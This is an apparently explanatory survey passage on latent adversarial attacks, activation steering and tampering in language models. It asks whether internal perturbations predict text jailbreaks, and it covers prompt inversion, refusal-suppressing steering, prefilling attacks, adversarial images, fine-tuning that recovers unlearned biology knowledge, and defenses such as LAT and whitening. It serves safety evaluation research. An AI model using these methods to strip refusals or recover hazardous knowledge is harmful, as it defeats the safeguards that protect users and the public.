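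If every prompt has its own states, someone who sees the states can in principle work out the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm called SipIt that does this from the states at every token position in one layer:

1. At the first position, try tokens from the vocabulary until one produces the observed state.
2. Keep that token and move to the next position.
3. Repeat until the end of the prompt.

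This works because the state at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a 20-token prompt takes at most two million trials, although there are 10^100 possible prompts. Ordinary input search can't work this way, because it can't confirm that one token is right before choosing the next.

SipIt uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On GPT-2, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, taking 28 seconds on average, compared with more than an hour when it tried tokens in random order.

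The algorithm also tolerates some error in the states. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the states that two different tokens would produce at a given position. If the observed state is off by less than Δ/2, it is still closer to the correct token's state than to any other, so SipIt recovers the original prompt. So if a latent attack moves the state at each position by less than Δ/2, SipIt returns the original prompt even if the attack changes the model's answer.

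### Steered states that no prompt reproduces

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) asked whether a prompt could produce the states that activation steering creates. Steering adds a fixed vector v, scaled by a strength λ, to the residual stream at every token position of the prompt and the reply. The defense that Assogba and colleagues compared with LAT used this kind of steering.

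Their first theorem shows that if the steering vector v and the model's initial parameters are both random, the probability that a steered state equals a state some prompt produces is zero. The proof adapts the one for injectivity. The distance between a steered state and a candidate prompt's state is a real-analytic function of the parameters and v together that isn't zero everywhere, so each candidate matches with probability zero. Since there are only finitely many candidates, the probability that any of them matches is also zero.

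Researchers usually compute a steering vector by running the model on two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, averaging the states for each set, and subtracting one average from the other. This difference-of-means vector depends on the same parameters as the states it will change, so the first theorem doesn't cover it.

A match is easy to arrange if each set has only one prompt. The vector is then h(A) − h(B), and adding it to h(B) gives h(A), which prompt A produces. The second theorem therefore requires at least two prompts in each set. Under that condition, the steered state again has probability zero of matching any given prompt's state.

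The proof also assumes that the two sets include prompts of different lengths, and that no token position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Mishra and colleagues say that both assumptions hold for all practical sets. But the second, as stated, fails for chat models, whose templates usually begin every prompt with the same tokens. The proof doesn't cover this case, though it can probably be repaired, since tokens shared by both sets tend to cancel in the subtraction.

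The third theorem covers the case where someone chooses v to force a match at one position. Suppose again that each state is a single number. One prompt produces the states 2 and 5 at two consecutive positions, and the prompt to be imitated produces 6 and 7. Adding 4 turns the 2 into a 6 but turns the 5 into a 9 instead of a 7. Under the theorem, a forced match like this fails at the next token with probability one.

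This failure depends on using the same vector at every position. LAT's adversary chooses a separate perturbation for each position, so in this example it could add 4 and then 2. With a large enough budget, it could copy all the states that another prompt of the same length produces at the attacked layer. A gradient search is very unlikely to land exactly on those states, but the third theorem doesn't rule it out.

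### Trying to invert steered states

Mishra and colleagues then ran SipIt on steered states from three small chat models (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B). One steering vector suppressed refusals, and the other gave the model an "evil" persona. They used ten prompts for each.

The SipIt algorithm recovered every prompt from its unsteered states. On steered states, it failed at the first token for every prompt and every model, because no token's state was close to the steered one. When it was made to accept the nearest token at each position, it usually returned the original prompt, sometimes with small errors such as a wrong template token at the end. Without steering, the models behaved normally on these reconstructed prompts.

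The failure at the first token is weaker evidence than it sounds. At that position the model has read only one token, so it can produce only one state per vocabulary entry. SipIt has to fail unless the steering vector equals the difference between two of those states. In a chat service, the first token is typically fixed, so only one state is reachable there and any change to it produces an unreachable state.

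SipIt also searches only for prompts of the same length as the original, with each token in the same position. A longer prompt might produce similar states at later positions. The researchers tried some longer prompts, including ones with many examples, but none reproduced the steered states.

In a preliminary test, they also optimized soft prompts of 1 to 15 vectors, placed before a prompt, to reproduce the steered answer, again without success. If the search had been exhaustive, its failure would have ruled out all text prefixes of those lengths, but gradient descent can miss solutions that exist, and the theorems don't cover soft prompts.

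### Why an exact match is the wrong test

The theorems hold because a finite number of prompts can produce only isolated points in a continuous space. Almost every state is therefore unreachable, including states that differ trivially from a reachable one. The theorems still apply when a steering vector is divided by a billion, although the model's answer will almost certainly stay the same. Proving that a state is not exactly reachable therefore doesn't show whether the perturbation matters.

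Exact matches are also hard to define on real hardware, because the same prompt can give slightly different activations depending on which other prompts the computer processes alongside it. Under a strict test, a prompt might fail to match its own state from an earlier run. Mishra and colleagues therefore counted a token as a match in their main tests if its state was roughly ten times closer than the next best token's.

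Whether a real input can produce the perturbed state also depends on the number format. If a computer rounds activations to multiples of 0.01, adding 0.004 to a value already on that grid changes nothing, so the perturbed state is reachable. With finer rounding, the same perturbation changes the value and usually produces an unreachable state, even though the model may behave identically in both cases.

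The theorems also concern states, whereas developers care about behavior. Mishra and colleagues write that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt", but this doesn't follow. Let F be the set of states from which the model misbehaves, and R the set of reachable states. A latent attack finds a state s in F, and the theorems say that s is almost surely not in R. But the model can fail in deployment whenever any state belongs to both sets:

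$$s \in F \text{ and } s \notin R \quad\not\Rightarrow\quad F \cap R = \varnothing$$

The earlier model with one hidden value, h, misbehaved whenever h was above 5. The adversary found h = 5.5, which no input could produce, but the failure was still real because the trigger could produce h = 10.

In one of the paper's tests, the researchers put a steered answer in the prompt and told Llama to copy it. The model reproduced the text word for word, although its activations differed from the steered ones. An attacker learns nothing new from copied text, but the test confirms that a model can give the same answer from different states.

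Mishra and colleagues have better support for a narrower claim, that steering a model successfully doesn't by itself show that a prompt could do the same. The theorems support this claim because they show that a steered state need not come from any prompt. They don't settle whether a prompt could produce the same behavior through a different state.

### How close is close enough

A perturbed state would be good evidence of a real failure if some input came close enough to it. Let r be the distance from the perturbed state s to the nearest state in which the model behaves well. Any input x for which

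$$\lVert h(x) - s \rVert < r$$

must then also make the model misbehave. In the one-value model, s is 5.5 and r is 0.5, so an input that put h anywhere between 5 and 6 would cause the failure.

The test is whether some input produces a state close to the perturbed one in the respects that determine the model's later behavior. Overall distance to the nearest reachable state can't settle this alone. If inputs can produce only 0 and 10, the reachable state nearest to 5.5 is 10, which is 4.5 away. If there is no trigger and inputs can produce anything from 0 to 1, the nearest reachable state is 1, which is also 4.5 away, but only the first model has a real failure. In the inversion experiments, the nearest prompt was usually the original one, on which the model behaved normally.

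Mishra and colleagues leave to later work the question of whether real prompts can produce states close to the steered ones, along with a theory of quantized models, whose numbers are rounded to save memory. They did test a 4-bit version of Llama and found that its steered states were also far from those produced by any prompt they tried. Other research provides some evidence on how close real inputs can come, and that evidence is clearest for images.

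In *VISOR*, Phute and Balakrishnan (2025) optimized images to make a model's activations approximate those produced by a steering vector. A single image had to work across many prompts. The table shows the percentage of probability a model gave to refusing when choosing between refusing and complying. The written instruction was a system prompt, which tells the model how to behave throughout a conversation.

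| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Idefics2-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 64.3 | 52.0 |
| Steering vector, more refusal | 93.4 | 81.7 |
| Image, more refusal | 83.1 | 94.0 |
| Written instruction, more refusal | 82.4 | 83.2 |
| Steering vector, less refusal | 33.4 | 30.0 |
| Image, less refusal | 41.7 | 23.1 |
| Written instruction, less refusal | 69.8 | 56.5 |

On LLaVA, the images had about two thirds of the steering vector's effect or slightly more. On Idefics2, they had a larger effect than the steering vector they were meant to imitate, so they can't have reproduced the vector's states exactly. The paper doesn't report how far the activations remained from their targets.

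These results also show why counting inputs is misleading. The experiments used a baseline image of 384 by 384 pixels. With three colors and 256 levels for each, there are about 10^1,065,000 possible images of that size. Because that number is finite, images too can produce only isolated states, and almost no steered state is one of them. Yet the images had much the same effect on behavior as steering.

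The type of access also mattered. Images made both models refuse less, but written instructions to refuse less did not work on either. The researchers tried only one fixed instruction in each direction, though, so a better prompt might also have worked. An attacker may not need the target model's weights. *VISOR++* (2025) found that one image could imitate the steering vectors of two models, and it reported early signs of an effect on others, including some whose weights aren't public.

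For text, the most direct test is in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026). It uses the discrete search of Greedy Coordinate Gradient to look for text that, when added to a prompt, brings the model's ordinary activations close to the steered ones, rather than text that produces a particular answer. It compares the activations at the template tokens just before the reply, over four layers. Those tokens are present however long the prompt becomes, so the method avoids SipIt's restriction on length.

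According to the paper, the added text can reproduce the steering vector's effect without any change to the activations during the reply. The distance that remains after the search is an upper limit on how far the steered state is from the nearest state that text can produce. A large distance is harder to interpret than a small one, because a better search might have found text that produces a closer state.

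Some researchers instead adjust the steering to resemble a prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measures the relative error between activations produced by prompts and by several steering methods. It finds that different steering vectors can produce activations similar to the prompted ones, so a vector's direction alone doesn't determine how realistic its effects are.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) derives the exact condition under which steering and a prompt change a hidden state by the same amount. The condition depends on the hidden state, so a vector that satisfies it for one state generally won't for another. This is consistent with the third theorem, in which a forced match no longer holds at the next token.

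A search can also try to match only part of the perturbed state. *ContextBench* (2025) tests methods that edit text to activate a chosen internal feature while keeping the text fluent. If a latent attack works mainly by strengthening one feature, text that strengthens the same feature may cause the same failure, even if the rest of the state it produces is very different. A developer could check this by running the model on that text. Learned models of realistic activations could let the developer avoid a separate text search for each perturbation, but they would only estimate which states are plausible.

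## Whether a failure found inside the model predicts failures on real inputs

A tester who makes a model misbehave by changing its activations usually wants to know whether a user could make it misbehave with text. This could mean that some text produces the same internal state, or only that some text produces the same bad behavior. The non-surjectivity theorems rule out nearly all exact matches between states, but they don't settle whether text can produce the same behavior.

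Behavioral experiments have mixed results. Among closely related models, some attacks on a model's internals (latent attacks) help predict how well text attacks will work. But strong latent attacks succeed against nearly every model, including one that fully resisted a text attack, so their success alone predicts little about text attacks.

### Different states, same behavior

Later layers use the thousands of numbers in a hidden state to choose one token, so many states lead to the same choice. Suppose a model has two hidden values, a and b, and answers a harmful request whenever a + b is above 10. An ordinary harmful request gives a = 2 and b = 3, so the model refuses. Steering adds 7 to a, raising the sum to 12, so the model answers. A long prompt full of examples of compliance gives a = 1 and b = 12, a sum of 13, so the model also answers.

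The steered state (9, 3) is 7 away from the ordinary state (2, 3) but about 12 away from the state that the long prompt produces (1, 12). A tester who searched for text by minimizing this distance would therefore favor the ordinary prompt over the long one, even though only the long one reproduces the behavior.

If some text reproduced all the internal states that the rest of the computation uses, it would cause the same failure. Text could also cause the failure without matching those states. Researchers have found prompts that produce the same behavior as some internal interventions.

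"The same behavior" can also be defined more or less strictly. It could require only that the prompt stop the model from refusing, that it produce a harmful answer, or that it reproduce the steered answer word for word. Testers usually care about the harmful answer.

### More examples, greater distance

Mishra and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models when they tried to imitate steering with examples. They steered Llama-3.2-1B into answering harmful requests and collected the answers. They then turned steering off and placed 1 to 64 of these request-and-answer pairs in front of a new harmful request. To see whether the examples had the same internal effect as steering, they compared the activations at the new request and its answer with those that steering produces there without examples.

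The activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples, and the distance grew as the researchers added examples. Yet with 32 or 64 examples the model often stopped refusing. Mishra and colleagues conclude that examples and steering produce a similar result in different ways. The activations also stayed far from the steered ones in a Qwen model, a Gemma model and a compressed version of Llama, although the distance rose only slightly and the success rates followed different patterns.

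The experiment shows that text can stop a model from refusing without bringing its activations closer to the steered ones. It is weaker evidence that the mechanisms differ, because the distance includes every difference between two states, even those unrelated to refusal. Suppose steering moves a state by 7 units in one direction, and the examples move it by the same 7 units plus 10 units at a right angle. The distance to the steered state then rises from 7 to 10, even though the examples have reproduced the whole effect of steering. Sixty-four examples change the context a great deal, so some movement of this kind is likely. The paper doesn't report how far the examples moved the state along the steering direction, or a comparison with equally long harmless prefixes, either of which would be a better test.

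Prompts also change activations less evenly across tokens than steering usually does. *Steer Like the LLM* measured how much a prompt asking for flattery changed the activations of Llama-3.2-3B at each token of the reply. The change was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas steering usually adds the same vector at every token. This alone would make the two sets of activations differ, even if they led to the same answer.

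The measure of behavior is also loose, because Mishra and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases. In one sample answer, a model that had seen 64 examples responded to a request for hacking software with a plan to promote a secure network on social media. The model didn't refuse, but its answer doesn't show the steered behavior.

### A model that resists text but not steering

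Mishra and colleagues also compared a simple text attack with steering on 572 harmful requests. The text attack is a minimal form of prefilling that sets only the beginning of the reply. Steering removes the activation direction associated with refusal. One of the models tested was a version of Llama-3-8B that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained with latent adversarial training (LAT).

| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
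|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B with LAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100.0% |

The result for the LAT model shows that a model can be highly vulnerable to steering yet completely resistant to a particular text attack. It doesn't show that the model resists text in general, and Sheshadri and colleagues had already broken their LAT-trained Llama-3 by hand. A tester who took the 91% steering result as a sign that some text would work would have been right, but couldn't have told from it which text.

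Between the two versions of Llama-3-8B, training lowered the success rate of the text attack by 92.8 percentage points and that of steering by only 8. This helps a developer who offers the model only through a text interface much more than one who publishes the weights. Training against one kind of latent perturbation also need not protect against another. The LAT adversary made bounded changes at the prompt's positions, whereas steering also acts on the reply.

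The same comparison shows why steering is a poor predictor here. Suppose a tester has one of these two models, with equal chances of either, and steers it on one randomly chosen request. If steering succeeds, the probability that the model is the one vulnerable to the text attack is

$$\frac{0.990}{0.990+0.910} \approx 52\%$$

so the tester has learned almost nothing. If steering fails, the probability drops to 0.010/(0.010 + 0.090), or 10%. These figures describe only two models, but any attack that nearly always succeeds has the same weakness: its rare failures carry most of the information. The scoring adds further uncertainty, because steering that made a model incoherent would also remove the refusal phrases and count as a success.

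A tester could weaken the attack until its success rate differs between models. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which compares defenses against jailbreaks and backdoors, reports that unrestricted embedding attacks essentially always succeed against every method it tests. The paper therefore limits how many of the numbers in each embedding the attacker may change, such as 112 of 3,584 in one setting for Gemma-2-9B. Limiting the size of the perturbation would not have helped much, because the successful attacks barely changed the length or direction of the embeddings. Restricting the attack in this way makes it useful for comparing defenses, but a tester still needs evidence that it ranks them in the same order as text attacks do.

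### The argument from engineering safety margins

Engineers often test a structure under more stress than it will face in use. In *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, a talk on attacks on a model's internals, Casper (2024) gives the example of a building designed to hold five times its maximum load. By analogy, a model that behaves well when someone changes its activations or weights should also behave well when users can change only the text.

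Latent perturbations and prompts have no common scale, unlike the test load and real load on a building. A floor that holds five tonnes will hold one tonne placed in the same way, but a bounded latent attack can leave out many states that prompts produce. Only experiments can show whether the internal test is harder than real prompts in practice.

Casper said in the talk that such an experiment was the next step. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) carried it out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*.

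### Forecasting text attacks from tampering

Che and colleagues use "tampering" for any attack that changes a model's activations or weights. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress Llama-3-8B's knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight versions of the model during training with each method and added one published model, for a total of 65.

They then tried to recover the knowledge with eleven attacks. Five changed only the text: two gradient-guided token searches, a search for fluent text, a version of the rewriting attack PAIR, and a prompt written by hand. Six tampered with the model:

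- perturbing the embeddings
- perturbing the activations at layer 5
- pruning, which deletes the 15% of weights that matter least
- fine-tuning on harmless text
- two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers, one that updates all the weights and one that trains a small set of added weights

Each attack had to work across many questions. The latent attack, for example, used one perturbation on the fixed sentence that introduces every question. A perturbation fitted to each question separately might supply the answer itself. But a single perturbation can't contain the answers to questions it wasn't fitted to, so if it raises the score on them, the model must still have had some of the knowledge.

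The researchers compared how much each attack raised a model's score. Across the 65 models, the gains from four kinds of tampering (latent attacks, embedding attacks, pruning and harmless fine-tuning) all correlated with the gains from text attacks. The gains from different text attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, while the correlations involving tampering varied more and were generally weaker.

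Fine-tuning on biology papers came closer to providing a safety margin. The better of the two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. The table shows scores for five of the eight methods, using the saved version that best combined unlearning with general ability. Guessing would score 25%.

| Training of Llama-3-8B | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
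|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

In every unlearned model in the table, tampering recovered more than text did, but the gain from tampering is a poor guide to the gain from text. Tampering raised the gradient-difference model's score by 42 points and text raised it by 2. For RMU, the gains were 31 and 8. RMU therefore looks safer than the gradient-difference model under tampering but less safe under text. An estimate that is nearly always too high can still be useful for caution, but a developer can't use it to judge which of two models users are more likely to break.

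TAR, which trains a model to withstand fine-tuning, was the only method that largely resisted tampering. But the TAR model had lost most of its ability to write fluently, as had the gradient-difference model.

### How far the forecasts reach

The text attacks in this experiment were all well known, so Che and colleagues also used a private one to get closer to an unforeseen attack. It came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and most of the research team had no access to it. The correlations were weaker for this attack, and the researchers single out only pruning and harmless fine-tuning as still clearly related to its success. Fine-tuning on biology papers matched or beat the private attack on 60 of the 65 models. So the evidence that latent and embedding attacks predict text attacks is weakest for unforeseen attacks, where testers need it most.

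The researchers also asked whether tampering helps testers who already have text attacks. They used combinations of attacks to predict the worst result that any text attack would obtain, holding out one unlearning method at a time. With three attacks as predictors, the best combination of text attacks explained 77% of the variation, and the best combination that could also include tampering explained 82%. Some gain was almost inevitable, since the larger pool includes all the text-only combinations. Che and colleagues argue that the experiment probably understates the value of tampering. The two strongest text attacks were very similar, with a correlation of 0.88, so one could be used to predict the other, but a new attack might resemble neither. Tampering didn't help predict the average result of the text attacks.

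The correlations are also less secure than they look because of other features of the design. The 65 models came from only eight methods, and successive versions from one training run resemble each other. The researchers acknowledge that the models aren't independent and don't treat their p-values as formal tests. Some of the correlation may simply reflect how much each model had unlearned. A version saved early in training retains most of the biology knowledge, so neither text attacks nor tampering can raise its score much, whereas both have more room to raise the score of a later version. The researchers gave well-unlearned models more weight, which reduces this effect but may not remove it.

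The forecasts also weakened when the task changed. Tampering results from the original test did little to predict how a model would score on a separate biology test from the UK AI Security Institute, once the researchers had accounted for the model's original score. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning were again the exceptions.

Results for jailbreaks were less clear. Che and colleagues tested nine existing versions of Llama-3-8B, eight meant to refuse harmful requests and one meant to comply with everything. Fine-tuning beat the best of five text attacks on all eight models meant to refuse. But the success of tampering did not clearly correlate with the success of those text attacks, which isn't surprising with nine models. It did correlate with the success of a private multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. That attack was often stronger than tampering, so tampering did not provide the supposed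 safety margin against it.

All these models came from Llama-3-8B, and other families may behave differently. *TamperBench* tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and finds that post-training is associated with opposite changes in tamper resistance in Llama-3 and Qwen3.

The best evidence for a safety margin therefore comes from changing weights. No comparable evidence shows that latent perturbations bound the effects of text inputs. In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) similarly shifts emphasis toward weight changes, saying that LAT helped but did not solve the problem as hoped, and proposing resistance to fine-tuning as a possible basis for arguing that even a model with private weights is safe.

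### Steering and examples as changes in one belief

A theory of why internal and textual attacks should agree would make the forecasts easier to trust. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose one. They treat a model as having a degree of belief in a concept, such as "I am answering as a psychopath". In Bayesian terms, steering changes the model's prior belief, and each example in the prompt adds evidence. Both affect the same quantity, the log-odds of the concept:

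$$\log \frac{P(\text{concept})}{1-P(\text{concept})} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here b is the starting belief, m is the strength of steering, and N is the number of examples. The constant a sets how much steering matters, γ sets how much examples matter, and α makes each further example count for less.

The formula can be used to calculate how many examples a given amount of steering replaces. Suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so N examples add √N to the log-odds. Without steering, the model needs 36 examples to reach even odds. If steering adds 3 to the log-odds, it needs only 9. Probabilities change fastest near even odds, so a small change in steering or in the number of examples can move the model from mostly refusing the persona to mostly adopting it.

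Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say certain things. The questions covered five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism, and the prompts contained up to 128 examples. The researchers fitted the constants on some steering strengths and predicted the model's answers at others. The predicted probabilities correlated with the actual ones at r = 0.98, and the predicted number of examples needed to reach even odds correlated with the measured number at r = 0.97.

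This is strong evidence that steering and examples can have interchangeable effects on an answer, but weaker evidence that a tester could discover a text failure by steering. The researchers fitted γ and α to data that already included examples, so someone with only steering results couldn't do the conversion. They also chose behaviors that they expected a model to adopt almost completely within 128 examples, so the experiment can't show how often steering produces behavior that no prompt would.

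The formula also describes only averages over many prompts, and it stopped working when steering became too strong. Steering had an effect only at one or a few layers, and on some models, such as Phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect. Each steering vector represented a concept chosen in advance, whereas a latent attack that optimizes a separate perturbation for each prompt may not correspond to a change of belief in any concept.

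Mishra and colleagues object that steering and examples are not equivalent inside the model, citing their own experiment with examples. Steering can produce states that no prompt produces, so there may be no set of examples that takes the model through the same states. They also compare the theory to earlier claims that learning from examples works like gradient descent, which held in idealized models but were hard to confirm in real ones.

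The objection counts against a claim that the two methods share a mechanism in every detail, but much less against the formula, which predicts answers and doesn't require the methods to produce the same states. In the earlier example with two hidden values, steering and examples produced very different states, but both raised a + b, and only the sum affected the answer. If belief works like that sum, both papers' results can be correct. The objection is more serious for strong steering, which takes the model far from its usual states. Bigelow and colleagues found that their formula fails there, and a latent attack is likely to steer that strongly.

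### Attacks that do not carry over to other models

Text attacks found on one model often work on others. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on internal representations mostly don't transfer to other models.

Suppose two networks compute the same function, but one stores a piece of information in its first hidden value and the other in its second. Any input that fools one will also fool the other, but an attack that adds 1 to the first hidden value affects only the network that stores the information there.

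Gupta and colleagues worked this out for longer vectors. Let w be the vector a network uses to read its output from its hidden state, and let the other network hold a randomly rotated copy of that state. The best perturbation of a given size for the attacked network points along w. If the attacker applies it unchanged to the other network, the ratio of the effects is

$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

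where Q is the rotation. R is the cosine of the angle between w and its rotated copy. It is as likely to be negative as positive, and its typical size shrinks as the vectors get longer. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the average size of the effect is about 1.2% of the original.

The experiments are consistent with this. The researchers trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Changes to the images fooled classifiers that the attack had not been fitted to, but changes to hidden activations rarely did, even when the researchers fitted the attack to several classifiers at once. Attacks at the earliest layer they tested transferred best to other classifiers, perhaps because the classifiers had diverged least there.

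Soft prompts of 80 vectors, optimized against one language model, produced harmful answers from that model but mostly failed to make other models with vectors of the same length more harmful. The exceptions were models with very similar internal representations. In a separate test on 16 models that accept both text and images, text attacks fitted to two models had success rates on the others ranging from 0% to 100%.

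Text may still be able to produce a behavior even when the latent attack that causes it fails to transfer to another model. In the two-network example, both networks fail on the same real inputs, but the latent attack doesn't transfer because the perturbation depends on how one model stores information. The example counts against a common reason for doubting that latent failures matter, which is that a weakness in how models handle language should presumably appear in more than one model.

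Gupta and colleagues also treat image attacks on language models as attacks on representations, because images enter the model as vectors. These attacks generally transferred only between models with similar representations. But users can send images to a model, so an attack that doesn't transfer can still threaten the model it was built for.

A company can't use a perturbation found on a public model to learn about a different, private one. Che and colleagues avoided this problem by building each latent attack from scratch for the model they tested.

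### What a tester can infer

A latent failure shows that the model can still produce the behavior from some internal state. This finding is useful when the behavior requires knowledge, such as answering biology questions, and one perturbation also works on questions it was not fitted to. It is much less informative when the behavior is producing a short harmful phrase. If the weights are public, the failure is also a direct threat.

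If users can send only text, a failure found inside the model is a reason to search for text that causes it. That reason is weaker if the same attack often succeeds against models known to resist text attacks. A tester should therefore worry more when a limited attack that fails on most resistant models succeeds than when unrestricted steering does. The number of latent failures doesn't indicate how many users will encounter one, and only finding a prompt that works directly confirms that text can cause the failure.

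Finding no latent failure can be more informative, if the attack was capable of finding one. A tester can check this by running the attack with the same settings on a similar model that is known to fail. If the attack finds no failure there either, the result on the new model means little. If it easily makes the known model fail, the contrast is evidence that the new model is more robust, at least to the kind of change the attack makes.

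The attack should also differ from the ones used in training, or it may miss weaknesses like the one that steering exposed in the LAT version of Llama-3-8B. For a model whose users can send only text, the strongest reassurance would be resistance to new text attacks and to fine-tuning, together with evidence that the model can still write.

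## Restricting perturbations to states that text could plausibly produce

A latent attack would raise fewer false alarms if the adversary could choose only states that some text might produce. Nobody can list those states, but a developer can record the activations that ordinary text produces and keep the adversary close to them. Simple versions of this restriction have made little clear difference in adversarial training. Researchers have tested more elaborate versions mainly in steering and evaluation, where they work well. Every version risks excluding states that rare but real inputs produce, because those states may be unlike anything in the recordings.

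### Equal distances, unequal plausibility

Latent adversarial training (LAT) normally limits only the length of a perturbation. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* and work by Assogba and colleagues still used a plain length limit in 2026. But a perturbation's length is a poor guide to how unusual the resulting state is.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, a and b, whose activations usually rise and fall together. Each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, and their correlation is 0.96. On a graph, the states that ordinary text produces form a long, thin cloud around the line a = b, with a standard deviation of 7 along the line and 1 at right angles to it.

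An adversary that starts from (0, 0) with a budget of 5 can reach both of these states:

| Perturbed state | Length of the change | Standard deviations from average | Ordinary states at least this far out along the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.5, 3.5) | 5 | 0.7 | About 48% |
| (3.5, −3.5) | 5 | 5 | About one in 1.7 million |

The last column assumes a normal distribution. Moving both neurons up together produces a common state, while moving them apart produces one that a developer would almost never see. Both changes are within the norm bound, and a gradient search selects whichever does more damage.

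### Restrictions tried in adversarial training

Casper and colleagues clipped the perturbed activations in all their attacks to keep the adversary out of irrelevant parts of the latent space. They allowed no value outside the range between the smallest and largest unperturbed activations across all neurons in the current batch. This limits individual values but still allows unfamiliar combinations of them. In the two-neuron example, if a batch contained values from −15 to 15, clipping would allow (3.5, −3.5) and even (15, −15), which is 21 standard deviations from the average. Because the researchers clipped every attack, their results don't show how much clipping mattered.

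The example may also explain why the researchers saw no clear difference when they scaled each neuron's perturbation by how much that neuron normally varies. Both neurons have a standard deviation of 5, so the adversary can still move them apart as freely as it can move them together. The point (3.5, −3.5) is strange because of the relationship between the neurons, which per-neuron scaling ignores.

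*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) normalizes perturbations to align them statistically with the model's activations, mainly to keep the model's output coherent. The paper pairs its attack with a form of fine-tuning on perturbed layers and reports better robustness to latent perturbations without a loss of general ability. But coherent output doesn't guarantee that any text could produce the perturbed state.

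Whitening takes the relationship between neurons into account. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which activations vary, then measures each change in standard deviations along those directions. If u is the change along the line a = b and v is the change at right angles to it, the whitened length is

$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{u}{7}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{v}{1}\right)^2}$$

With a whitened budget of 1, the adversary can move 7 units along the line but only 1 unit away from it.

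Sheshadri and colleagues tested whitening in their experiment on unlearning Harry Potter. They called the usual norm ball "arguably unnatural" for hidden activations, because activations vary more in some directions than others. They computed the directions from passages about Harry Potter and rewritten versions with the specific references replaced by generic ones. The aim was to make the adversary work with coherent features that distinguish the two. They also switched to training a small set of added weights, called a low-rank adapter. Lower familiarity scores mean better unlearning:

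| Training of Llama-2-7B | Familiarity | Familiarity with a summary in the prompt | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup, no LAT | 4.2% | 11.6% | 45.6% |
| Original setup, ordinary LAT | 2.7% | 3.9% | 43.9% |
| Adapter, no LAT | 5.8% | 13.0% | 43.2% |
| Adapter, whitened LAT | 5.0% | 11.9% | 44.0% |

Sheshadri and colleagues concluded that the new setup gave weaker unlearning but a better trade-off with general ability. Adding whitened LAT raised the MMLU score by 0.8 points, whereas adding ordinary LAT lowered it by 1.7. But the two LAT models ended with almost the same MMLU score, and the whitened one retained more of the knowledge it was meant to unlearn. The trade-off looks better mainly because the adapter model without LAT scored lower than the other baseline. The experiment also can't separate the effects of whitening and the adapter, because it didn't include a model trained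 with the adapter and ordinary LAT.

Another restriction is to perturb only the prompt's token positions, which Sheshadri and colleagues did for a different reason. This makes the attack somewhat more realistic, because someone who can send only a prompt can't directly change the activations at the reply's positions, but it doesn't make the states at the prompt's positions more plausible. The researchers didn't report a comparison with attacks on the reply's positions, so the effect of this restriction is also unknown.

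A developer could also base the budget on how far real text moves the model's embeddings. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025), which uses LAT to make models less sensitive to wording, finds that the distance from a question to the paraphrase on which the model does worst is generally larger than the distance between two of its paraphrases. A budget that covers only typical paraphrases would therefore leave out many of the harmful ones. But because the budget limits distance and not direction, a larger one would also admit more states that no paraphrase produces.

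### A learned model of ordinary activations

Whitening models ordinary states as a cloud centered on their average and stretched along straight lines. If the states actually lay on a ring, their average would fall in the empty center, and whitening would treat that point as the most normal state. A more flexible model could learn the shape from data.

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran web documents through Llama models and recorded residual-stream activations at a middle layer. They then trained a diffusion model, the kind of system behind many image generators, on one billion of these activations to produce new ones like them.

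Training works by mixing real activations with random noise. If z₀ is a real activation and n is noise, the mixture is

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,n$$

where t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). The network sees the mixture and t, and learns to predict n − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. Moving the opposite way removes noise. For instance, if a one-number activation is 2 and the noise is −1, the mixture at t = 0.5 is 0.5. The correct prediction is −3, and moving half of that distance backwards returns the mixture to 2. In practice, many activations could have produced the same mixture, so the network predicts an average that favors the common ones.

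This gives a way to repair a state that steering has made unrealistic:

1. Add the steering vector to the activation.
2. Rescale each neuron to a standard scale and mix the result with an equal amount of noise.
3. Remove the noise in 20 steps.
4. Undo the rescaling and put the corrected state back into the language model.

The noise hides small details of the edited state, and the network fills them in using what it learned from real activations. Adding more noise lets the network correct more of the state but also erases more of the intended edit.

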